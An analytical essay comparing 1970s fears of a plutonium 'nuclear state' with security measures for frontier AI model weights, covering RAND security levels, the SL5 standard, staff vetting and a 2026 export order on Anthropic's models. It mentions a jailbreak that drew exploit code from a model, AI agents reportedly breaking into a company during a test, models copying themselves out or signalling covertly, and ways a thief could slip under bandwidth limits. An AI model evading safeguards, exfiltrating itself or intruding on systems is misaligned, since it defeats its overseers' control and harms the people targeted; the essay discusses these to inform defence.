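# Whether securing frontier AI would demand nuclear-style security-state measures

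## The plutonium argument and how it carries over to AI

Governments use security-state measures to keep dangerous technologies from their enemies: vetting, classification, surveillance, counter-espionage and, at the extreme, state ownership. The United States adopted all of these measures for the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Thirty years later, the nuclear industry planned to run civilian power stations on plutonium. Critics in the United States and West Germany doubted that a democracy could guard so much bomb material without extending those measures to ordinary workers and eventually to everyone.

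A version of that doubt has returned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run it. To keep foreign states from copying the weights, people in government and AI companies have proposed or adopted many of the old measures. Whether AI needs them depends partly on how well the nuclear comparison holds, and the critics of the 1970s worked out the nuclear side in some detail.

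### Why plutonium worried the critics

Ordinary reactors make plutonium as a by-product. The Nagasaki bomb held about six kilograms of it, and a large power reactor produces roughly two hundred kilograms a year, so a few dozen reactors make several tonnes. Plutonium in spent fuel is very hard to steal because the waste around it is so radioactive that moving it requires massive lead containers. The industry proposed to separate the plutonium chemically, mix it with uranium and burn it again. In *Policing Plutonium*, a Harvard law review article, Russell Ayres (1975) listed the new places where a thief could then reach it: on the road to the fuel factories, inside them, on the road to the reactors, and in storage there. Separated plutonium needs no heavy shielding, so a few people could carry it off in a light airtight container.

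Ayres also held that private groups had no other source of bomb material, since they lacked the technology and capital to produce it themselves. Similarly, according to a report excerpted in *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection on the website of the anti-nuclear group CCNR, the threat would emerge only if the industry recycled plutonium or introduced reactors that need highly enriched uranium. The choice about recycling was therefore unusually clear, because it would create tonnes of material that could be stolen where there had been almost none.

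### From bookkeeping to martial law

A thief who has plutonium needs little else to make a crude bomb. By 1975 the techniques were public, and the other parts were available from hardware and chemical suppliers. Ayres wrote that such a bomb could yield up to a kiloton, and that a thief could also kill many people just by dispersing plutonium in the air.

The industry guarded against theft mainly by tracking how much nuclear material entered and left each plant. These measurements were never exact, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency then in charge of nuclear power, tolerated an error of 0.5 percent for plutonium. For a plant that handled a tonne, that was five kilograms, nearly enough for a bomb. An employee could gradually steal that much before the accounts showed a loss, and accounting could not stop an armed gang from taking plutonium by force.

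Operators would therefore have to know their staff. Congress had already amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1974 so that the AEC could order investigations of workers' "character, associations, and loyalty". Ayres cited the Kerr-McGee plant in Cimarron, Oklahoma, where workers had to take lie detector tests that included questions about whether they had talked to reporters, belonged to the union or had an affair with a colleague. The company demoted those who refused. Most of this seems to have little to do with theft, but Ayres argued that that might not matter, because when one theft could destroy a city, a measure that helps even slightly looks worth having. The rest of the argument depends on this reasoning, which gives no clear point at which to stop adding measures.

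Security measures would also extend to people outside the industry. The Rosenbaum Report, a study for the AEC, recommended planning for an attack by fifteen trained men, up to three of them insiders. It also called for intelligence agencies to infiltrate groups that might attempt one. Ayres looked for legal limits on this and found few. The Supreme Court allowed almost unrestricted use of informers, and judges refused none of 816 wiretap warrant applications in 1971 and five of 860 in 1972.

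After a successful theft, the pressure would be far greater. Well-enclosed plutonium is about as hard to find as gold or heroin, so police would have to search houses. Ayres expected courts to justify these searches by citing *Camara v. Municipal Court*, which let building inspectors obtain warrants for whole areas. If the thieves threatened to set off a bomb, he expected curfews, detention and possibly military trials of civilians.

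He mainly concluded that civil liberties should be weighed before the first licence, because courts and legislatures might find the measures very hard to resist once plutonium was in circulation. He also proposed protections for after licensing began, such as wiretap rules set by Congress and civil-court review of any military convictions. He argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the effects of their projects, obliged the AEC to study the effects on civil liberties too, though he admitted that this was a novel reading of the law. He did not think the security measures would necessarily work. A determined infiltrator takes care to look innocent, so the country might give up its freedoms and lose a city anyway.

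### Jungk, Traube and the "nuclear state"

Robert Jungk took the case further in *The Nuclear State*, published in German in 1977. He had coined the term that February at a rally against the Brokdorf reactor, according to *Robert Jungk’s Stand Against Nuclear Energy*, from the Robert Jungk Bibliothek in Salzburg. Ayres had worried about theft. Jungk worried as much about how long the surveillance would last, since radioactive material needs guarding for thousands of years. He thought nuclear employers would have to look beyond workers' politics for anything suggesting "an instability, an unruly disposition, or even an unorthodox life-style". He also predicted that terrorism and fear of nuclear accidents would together push states to merge public and private data banks into one system for watching citizens.

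Jungk wrote as a campaigner, and some of his evidence is loose. For example, he quoted a list of reasons for rejecting job applicants, including smoking and homosexuality, from a survey of German companies, and inferred that the nuclear industry would be at least as strict.

The critics did have one striking case, that of Klaus Traube, a manager at Interatom, which was in charge of the plutonium-fuelled breeder reactor at Kalkar. West Germany's domestic intelligence service suspected him of passing secrets to sympathisers of terrorists. Agents monitored his telephone and post and found nothing solid. Around the turn of 1976 they broke into his home and planted a microphone. The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, had approved the operation, according to the German weekly Jungle World. Time magazine described the fear that a man who knew how to build an atom bomb was apparently consorting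 with the terrorists behind the hijacking of an Air France plane to Entebbe. The hijacking took place in June 1976, months after the bugging, so it cannot have been the original reason. The suspicion was false, and Traube lost his job over it.

The news magazine *Der Spiegel* exposed the bugging within weeks of Jungk's speech, and the anti-nuclear movement took it up at once. The radical American newspaper Fifth Estate printed a letter from West Germany in *Politics of the “Nuclear State”* (1977) that cited the bugging as an example of a development the writer called inevitable. A German book note in *Literaturuebersicht* (1978) described Jungk as treating the bugging as only the beginning.

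The case is good evidence for a narrower claim, that an intelligence service illegally bugged an innocent man because of his job and his acquaintances. But West Germany was hunting the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, and might have done the same to a chemist. Maihofer resigned over the scandal in 1978, but that depended on secret files getting out. In December 1977, members of the Bundestag were still asking the government whether somebody had paid for the files.

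### Three senses of "demand"

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), offers a way to judge how strong the critics' claim was. It distinguishes the claim that a technology requires certain social conditions, much as a car requires wheels, from the weaker claim that it is strongly compatible with them. Advocates of solar power made the weaker claim when they said that it suits a democracy without maintaining that it needs one. Winner also separated conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. He considered the atom bomb the clearest case of a requirement, because as long as it exists, it needs a rigid, centralised chain of command. That condition is internal, and democracies have to stop it from spreading to the rest of politics. Winner feared that with plutonium fuel it would spread.

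Winner was talking about practical necessity, and he conceded that no technology requires anything in an absolute sense. The concession deserves more weight than he gave it. A reprocessing plant would run perfectly well with no guards at all. Guards become necessary once people insist on a low risk of theft, and how low is for them to decide. To say that a technology "demands" a security measure can therefore mean any of the following:

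- The measure is technically necessary: nothing else would bring the risk down to a level that people will accept.
- The measure is the cheapest available: something else would do, but it costs more money or time.
- The measure is politically likely: officials will adopt it under pressure, whether or not they need it.

The environmentalist Denis Hayes, whom Winner quotes, came close to the technical sense when he wrote that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state. Ayres did not go that far. He mentioned two ways to make plutonium harder to steal, "spiking" it with highly radioactive material and grouping plants in nuclear parks, which he said were more expensive but less threatening to civil liberties. Some of the vetting and surveillance was therefore the cheaper option. His main forecast was political and concerned what frightened judges and legislators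 would do.

These claims have been only partly tested. President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in 1977, and the United States never developed a plutonium economy. France has reprocessed fuel at La Hague and burned the recovered plutonium in its reactors, and it is still a democracy. That is strong evidence against Hayes's claims but much weaker evidence against those of Ayres, whose worst predictions were about the aftermath of a theft.

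### Plutonium and model weights compared

| | Separated plutonium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A few kilograms of metal or oxide for one bomb | A file, often under a few terabytes, that anyone with access can copy |
| Detectability | Hard to find at a distance when well enclosed | No physical trace; a large transfer may show in network logs |
| Shortfall after theft | Yes, but small thefts vanish within the accounting error | None; the owner still has the original |
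| Loss of value | Negligible, with a half-life of about 24,000 years | Rapid, as newer models overtake it |
| Can it act by itself? | No | Yes, once somebody runs it with access to tools |

Some of these differences make weights harder to protect. There is nothing to count, so the bookkeeping that came first in nuclear safeguards has no equivalent, and protection depends on controlling who and what can reach the file. The last row adds a problem that Ayres never faced. A running model can execute code or send messages that its operators did not ask for, so a laboratory may have to contain the model as well as guard it.

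Other differences weaken the case for drastic measures. Searching a city for stolen plutonium makes sense because finding it ends the danger, but a thief may have made a hundred copies of a stolen file, so the most alarming part of Ayres's argument has no obvious counterpart in AI. Control after a theft would more plausibly centre on compute, the computing power that a thief needs to run the model at scale. Weights also have substitutes, since rival companies can train comparable models and some developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download. Guarding weights therefore mostly delays others from getting similar capabilities, and a lead of a year or so does not justify giving up a liberty for good. The counter-argument is that each new model brings a new lead to protect, and that a model able to help build a weapon keeps that ability after better ones appear.

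The argument's first step is its weakest when applied to AI. Ayres could estimate the explosive yield of a bomb made from stolen plutonium, but nobody can give a comparable figure for stolen model weights, because the harm depends on what the model can do, who has it and whether that person could have got much the same help elsewhere.

The likely thief is different too. Ayres had to consider criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees, and concluded that everyone would be a potential suspect. With model weights, the main fear is theft by foreign intelligence services, which gives a government less reason to watch the whole public and more reason to suspect laboratory staff with foreign passports or family abroad.

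### The measures for AI, and what to ask of each

The measures now in force or under discussion for frontier AI include:

- protecting weights against the most capable states, up to Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level that the research organisation RAND has defined;
- vetting laboratory staff, and applying export rules under which showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as exporting it;
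- prosecuting people who take AI secrets abroad;
- clearing private companies to hold classified information;
- testing models before release against a classified threshold, as Executive Order 14409 provides in the United States;
- monitoring compute, and making its sellers check who their customers are;
- moving the work into a government-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work.

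Nuclear history offers precedents for several of these, including the trials of scientists and the secrecy that kept accidents from the public. The same questions apply to old and new cases alike:

- What did the measure protect, and from whom? Guarding weights against a foreign state is a different job from guarding them against a careless employee.
- Whom did it bind? Staff can at least decline the job. Customers have less choice, and the public has none.
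- What security did it buy? This is usually the hardest to answer, because a theft that never happened leaves no record, and officials can credit the measure either way.
- What did it cost, in money and delay as well as in careers and open discussion?
- Would something less intrusive have done? Spiked plutonium is the model here: a change to the material that reduces the need to investigate the people.
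- Who could check it? In Traube's case the answer was a magazine with access to secret files.

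## The SL5 standard for guarding model weights against foreign states

A central idea in the draft standard for Security Level 5 is to make a data centre's outgoing connections too slow to carry a model's weights away in any useful time. This is the closest AI equivalent of spiking plutonium. The standard also includes vetting and monitoring of the kind that Ayres feared. How much a laboratory needs of each measure depends on what it wants to keep secret.

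### Where the security levels come from

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the security levels for protecting frontier models from theft. The report focused on weights because stealing them saves a thief the most work. Reproducing a leading model takes a great deal of compute, training data and research knowledge. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and enough compute to run it. RAND estimated running costs at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model processes. The thief could also ignore the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

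Weights are also easier to guard than a laboratory's other secrets, such as the model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorise. The weights file runs to terabytes, and most people who use a model never need to read it, so a laboratory can place it behind an interface that returns answers but does not allow copying.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. With the experts' help, they sorted possible thieves into five classes according to the resources behind an operation:

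1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. the cyber agencies of leading states, on routine operations;
5. the most capable of those agencies, on top-priority operations.

They then listed 38 ways to steal weights. An attack went on the list if someone had successfully carried it out or, where public evidence was missing, if enough of the experts vouched for it. The experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each class of thief. Each security level describes the defences that should hold against one class, so SL5 describes those that could plausibly withstand the fifth.

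These estimates are rounded averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. They are probably least reliable for the fifth class, since the most capable states hide their best operations. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing cases at Meta and the French company Mistral. No public evidence links either to a foreign state.

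### What the standard requires

RAND described what each level would look like. The SL5 Task Force, hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology, set out to turn the highest level into requirements that a laboratory could build to. It brought together around 50 people from AI laboratories, chip companies, data centre operators and government. The first version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls in ten families. Each control adds to one in the general security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

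The first version covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff programmes, so that laboratories could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes the attacker is a state operation with a budget of up to a billion dollars. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a description of the project, states the goal of enabling US laboratories to switch to SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. A laboratory could therefore prepare the buildings and hardware now and put off the daily restrictions until its models seemed to need them. Ayres expected the worst decisions to be made in an emergency, and preparing early might prevent some of them. But it might also make the restrictions easier to adopt when the case for them is weak.

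The standard protects "covered models" with several layers:

- **Staging area.** All data from outside waits here, physically separate from internal systems, until it passes screening for malicious content.
- **SL5 Network.** Staff develop, train and run covered models on this network, which has no connection to outside networks.
- **Weight Enclaves.** These are isolated sections of the SL5 Network that hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may write or try out code interactively.

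Everyday experiments take place in the wider SL5 Network, on confined machines. This includes experiments that covered models write and run themselves.

The buildings follow the rules that US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for their most sensitive material. The buildings have no windows, unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Shielding blocks radio emissions, which a foreign service could otherwise pick up and analyse. The task force's second reason for the shielding is that an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to communicate covertly.

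The chips also need new features. Each must carry a secret key from the factory, reject unsigned code and keep its memory unreadable to the computer that hosts it. It must also be able to prove to another machine that it is genuine and running approved software. Anthropic has described a related method called confidential inference, in which only servers that prove they are trustworthy can decrypt the data they process. Chip designers must include such features before manufacture, so laboratories must ask for them years ahead. The task force listed as an open question whether suitable chips would arrive in time.

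The standard would greatly restrict what a laboratory can do with a covered model. RAND assumed in 2024 that customers need a model online at all times, but the standard permits no external connections to the SL5 Network. Read literally, that rules out selling a covered model over the internet. Training across several sites would also be difficult, because Weight Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly and staff must move large files between them on encrypted physical media. The task force conceded that the best available screening for malicious data does not stop sophisticated attackers.

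### What a slow connection can do

The limit on traffic out of a Weight Enclave does more than any other control to make surveillance unnecessary. Hardware caps the number of bits that can leave each second, whatever the software or staff inside try to do. The minimum time needed to steal a file is its size in bits divided by that cap.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has a weight file of one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending that file out of a network would take about nine days at 10 megabits per second and about two and a half years at 100 kilobits per second.

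The same limit applies to the model's legitimate answers. The last column below assumes 32 bits per token and 50 tokens a second per user, which is faster than anyone reads.

| Outbound limit | Time for 1 TB to leave | Users served at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | About 2 hours | 625,000 |
| 10 megabits per second | About 9 days | 6,250 |
| 100 kilobits per second | About 2.5 years | About 60 |

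The strictest of these limits would suit a small research team but would be unworkable for a popular product. The task force acknowledged the problem. Its control assumes that covered models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and it calls for other controls where they are not. The task force also suggested ways to save bandwidth, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or analysing results inside the enclave and sending out only a summary.

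The limit works without anyone knowing who the thief is, so nobody has to read employees' messages or ask about their relatives. It applies equally to a bribed engineer, a hacker abroad and a model that tries to copy itself out. The last of these has been a less remote worry since OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Because models go out of date, a thief who needs two and a half years to receive the whole file will probably end up with a model that is no longer worth much.

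But the simple calculation can understate or overstate how long a theft would take. A thief who wants to avoid notice cannot use the whole connection. If network monitoring would catch anything above one percent of normal traffic, the 10-megabit limit protects the file for as long as the 100-kilobit limit does in the table. On the other hand, a thief might accept a less precise copy at half a byte per parameter, which would halve all the times. If a laboratory ran the model at ten sites, each with its own 100-kilobit limit, a thief could also take a tenth of the file from each and finish in about three months, so the limit that matters is the total across all copies. The task force has not yet set any numbers, and it expects each laboratory to choose its own based on the size of its models and the threat it faces.

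A limit on traffic also does not address several risks. An attacker who wants to sabotage a model only needs to get something in. Someone who carries a storage device out of the building avoids the network, which is one reason the standard also has rules for people. Outputs are small enough to pass easily. At 100 kilobits per second, a billion tokens of a model's answers would take less than four days to send, and a three-kilobyte note explaining a new training method would take a quarter of a second.

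*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* applies the same principle to people. It proposes that research on frontier models, including by auditors, take place in secure rooms on stripped-down laptops, with access to data only through a screen and keyboard. At ten kilobytes per screen, copying a terabyte would take a hundred million screens. The proposal still suggests adding software that looks for unusual user behaviour and locks the terminal, so some monitoring remains.

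### A data centre that only runs finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a narrower design that relies even more on engineering. These facilities would only run models that have already been trained, a process called inference. RAND says they can be built today with proven technology.

The design divides the facility into partitions and uses data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction. One common kind is an optical cable with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. An attacker who sends malicious code through such a link gets nothing back by the same route. The model's answers still have to leave, so security also depends on the protocols for passing data between partitions. RAND proposes formal verification of these protocols, meaning a mathematical proof that they do what their specification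 requires. Such a proof doesn't cover risks that the specification leaves out. It is also much easier to produce for a small system, which helps explain why RAND wants components with as few features as possible.

RAND acknowledged that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make these facilities unsuitable for general use. It recommended them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software is a particular problem for research because researchers change code constantly. A model could therefore be safe from a foreign intelligence service in the building that runs it but exposed in the one where the laboratory trained it. The SL5 standard tries to protect the model in both places, which is much harder.

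### How much of the burden falls on people

The 43 controls in the standard fall roughly into four groups. Some could go in more than one group, so the numbers are approximate.

| What the control applies to | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, networks and data | 21 | Outbound limits, signed code, radio shielding |
| Suppliers and components | 13 | Inspecting chips for tampering, keeping an inventory of suppliers |
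| What staff may do on site | 3 | Joint approval by two people, interlocking doors, a ban on wireless devices |
| Vetting and monitoring of people | 6 | Background screening, escorts, an insider-threat programme |

By this count, only about one control in seven involves investigating or watching people, but the proportion understates the effect of those controls. The screening control covers every position in the organisation, with five levels of vetting according to access, whereas the limit on traffic changes how a few machines behave. Another control extends the vetting levels to outside developers. The first version of the standard also leaves out many controls that SL5 would need, including most of those in existing high-security government baselines, and some of the missing controls apply to staff.

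Cost probably favors vetting over engineering, because shielded buildings and custom chips are far more expensive than background checks. A company that considered only cost might be tempted to do more vetting and less engineering. In the terms of the plutonium debate, the vetting would then be the cheapest measure rather than a technical necessity.

The standard requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, a rule that can partly replace vetting. The task force said this matters especially because private companies cannot vet people well enough to catch sophisticated spies. If a foreign service had recruited one custodian in a hundred, two custodians picked at random would both be working for it about once in ten thousand pairings. The benefit would be smaller in practice because the service would try to recruit two custodians who could approve operations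 together, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Still, the rule protects against a dishonest custodian without anyone having to identify them first.

Good engineering could also reduce the number of people who need close vetting. A researcher who sends questions to a model through a restricted interface cannot steal the weights, but the person who signs the enclave's code might be able to. If the enclave works, only custodians like the signer need the strictest checks, and the graduated levels partly reflect this. The task force doubts that private vetting can be adequate for these few people and expects that the government may have to help. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 listed personnel vetting among the forms of help the US government has offered AI companies, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

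The standard lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that its secure rooms meet the government specification. The task force listed as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification keeps the state off company premises, but outsiders would have to take the company's word for its security and its treatment of staff.

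### Where the laboratories stand now

No frontier laboratory appears to be close to SL5. The SL5 Task Force says that current best practice falls short of it and that, on the present path, laboratories will probably start automating AI research before they reach it. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, the task force's co-lead Lisa Thiergart described its mission as giving US laboratories the option of deploying SL5 within three years.

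These sources are less independent than they look. The task force exists to promote SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level, and its author, the RAND researcher Sella Nevo, also co-wrote the 2024 report. The sources make a good case that SL5 does not exist yet, but none is an outside audit of a laboratory, so they are much weaker evidence about which level any particular company has reached.

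In July 2026, NIST published the first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats to AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft implements a call in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Companies have their own reasons for moving slowly on security. The newsletter post *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes laboratory security teams as trying to improve security without slowing development, and the SL5 standard would slow it considerably.

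### What guarding the weights buys

Even if a laboratory reached SL5 and a foreign state never obtained its weights, the state could still download the best open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that these models trail the frontier by months, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also reported a lag of months in July. Perfect protection of each model's weights would therefore delay the state's access to comparable capabilities by months, unless developers stopped releasing open-weight models.

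A rival can also train its own model to imitate a better one by using the better model's answers to many questions as training data. Any laboratory that sells access to its model supplies such answers. The strictest form of SL5 would stop this by barring outside customers, but few companies could afford that for their main product. Hiding the model's intermediate reasoning probably makes imitation harder. Monitoring customers might also help, although that moves the surveillance from the staff to the public.

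A state that can spend a billion dollars on an operation could have paid for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra several times over, at the prices RAND cited, so saving money is unlikely to be its main reason for stealing model weights. Theft would save time, and it would help a state that lacked the chips or expertise to train such a model itself.

There are several good replies to the argument that a few months hardly matter:

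- **Defenders may need the time.** If a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, a lead of a few months gives people the chance to fix the worst ones before an attacker has an equally capable model.
- **A lead might grow.** If models start doing much of the work of AI research, whoever has the best model improves fastest. A stolen model would then help the thief to build the next one.
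- **The published lag may be too short.** Comparisons usually cover models that the public can use. A laboratory may have a better one in development, and that is the one a spy would want.
- **A thief can come back.** A single theft yields a model that soon ages, but a service with permanent access to a laboratory's network could take every new model and never fall behind.

The last reply is the most convincing because, under it, the loss from weak security is continuous while the lag of open-weight models stays the same. How much the others matter depends on how dangerous the models are, especially on whether the first few months of access allow harm that defenders would otherwise have prevented. A lead of a few months might justify windowless buildings for a model that could help disable a power grid, but hardly for an ordinary commercial model.

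The controls also differ in how much justification they need. An outbound limit reduces bandwidth and convenience, and a laboratory can loosen it once a model is out of date. Intrusive vetting is harder to undo, since nobody can take back what an investigator has learned or restore a career that ended because of a false suspicion. A lead of months is a much better argument for controls like outbound limits than for ones like intrusive vetting.

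### When the secret is an idea

Laboratories also want to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, but these are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), extended the five-level framework to these insights.

Stolen methods are valuable because better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model. According to the report, the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is almost a threefold improvement each year. If a state stole everything that a laboratory had learned in a year, and had none of it already, it could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the compute. It could also apply the methods to every later model, although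 other researchers would eventually discover many of them independently. Stealing the weights can also reveal some of the methods.

A limit on bandwidth doesn't protect such secrets, which exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on them. A researcher can accidentally give one away in a conference talk or over dinner. The RAND team found 44 ways to obtain insights, and their experts rated the ones that go through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the least capable.

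Protection at the lower levels is mostly routine good practice, which most frontier developers may already follow. The third level adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats, which a company could probably adopt and still operate as an ordinary company. At the fourth and fifth levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe shielded and isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people understand the whole. At its strictest, this would recreate some of the conditions of the Manhattan Project. The team also warned that some of these measures might be impossible without government help.

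Intelligence services ask thousands of people to keep secrets for life, and most do, which is some evidence that this kind of secrecy can survive researchers changing jobs often and taking what they know with them. But these services rely on clearances and the threat of prison, and their staff accept limits on what they may publish and whom they may meet. AI researchers are used to publishing papers and moving between companies, and many come from abroad. Adopting an intelligence service's rules might therefore protect a laboratory's existing ideas but reduce the number of new ones it produces.

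Whether securing frontier AI requires security-state measures therefore depends heavily on which secrets a laboratory has to keep. Engineering can provide most of the protection for weights, so intrusive measures can focus on the small group of people who have custody of them. Ideas are stored in people's heads, so changing the machines doesn't remove the reason to monitor the people who know them.

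The RAND team did not say which insights deserve the higher levels. Their example was a laboratory that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second. Its researchers could live fairly ordinary working lives, but the laboratory would have to accept that a determined state could learn many of its methods.

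## Vetting laboratory staff and the June 2026 export order on Anthropic

A laboratory that wants to keep its ideas from a foreign state has to decide which of its employees to trust. The SL5 standard relies on background checks that get stricter as an employee's access grows. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied a much cruder test, nationality. The Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign person access to its two newest models without a licence. The ban lasted 18 days and covered the company's own foreign staff in the United States. Nothing public suggests that officials suspected anyone on the staff.

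### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

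Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed an individual licence before it could transfer either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

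The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Within hours, it therefore switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

The department had used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it, without publishing a rule or inviting comments. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models, and to access to them, unprecedented. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies. Export control experts told Reuters that the law might not apply, because customers use a model remotely and never receive a copy. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the legal question open.

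### Three explanations

Officials and the company explained the order differently. Reuters reporters who saw the letter wrote that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Bloomberg reporters, who also saw it, wrote in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* that he did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be right, since he could name a danger without offering evidence for it.

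Anthropic believed that a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, had prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An unnamed senior official gave a third explanation in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the company had handled the concerns about Fable 5 so badly that it lost the government's trust.

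The jailbreak is the best documented of these. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

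The best defence of the order is that officials were worried about the next jailbreak. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. Someone who found a general way through the filters would have most of what Mythos 5 can do. Switching a model off for two weeks is also easy to reverse, unlike a large cyberattack.

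Nationality was a poor way to sort the users. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a Russian officer, who would probably have signed up under a false name. The government most likely used nationality because export law was the quickest power available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set by statute.

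The effect on staff may have been partly deliberate. Just Security cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models. The industry objected, and the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June did not include the idea. Earlier in the year, the government had also put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. No evidence shows that this dispute caused the June export order, but outsiders have little means of ruling it out when officials act by private letter against one company.

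### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the text quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was the better guarded of the two. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were, since the approved organisations were few and known. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

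In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on the release of these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as Reuters reported it in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments:

- earlier access to new models and their safeguards for government testers;
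- quick notice to the government of serious jailbreaks;
- staff and compute for joint research;
- work with other companies towards a voluntary security standard.

It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

None of these published terms concerns staff vetting or users' nationality. A change to the safeguards, which applies equally to everyone, resolved the dispute, at least in public. The government could have asked for that change without shutting out any foreign employees, though Anthropic might not have acted as quickly without the order.

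The order harmed far more than the foreign users. By Anthropic's account, it had to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he did not like the government picking the customers. The order also did lasting harm that is harder to measure. When Lutnick relaxed it in June, he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. A foreign researcher considering an offer from an American laboratory now knows that the government can cut off access to the main tool of the job in an afternoon.

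### How other industries employ foreign engineers

The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under US export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. Letting someone read a design, or explaining it aloud, can count as a release. If an engineer from India joins an American chip maker, the firm needs a licence to show her any design that it would need a licence to send to India. Permanent residents and people with refugee status are not foreign persons under the rule, so it mostly affects employees on temporary visas.

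Normally, whether an employee needs a licence depends on the technology and where the employee comes from, and many employees never need one. The June order made no such distinctions and treated a Canadian researcher exactly like a Chinese one.

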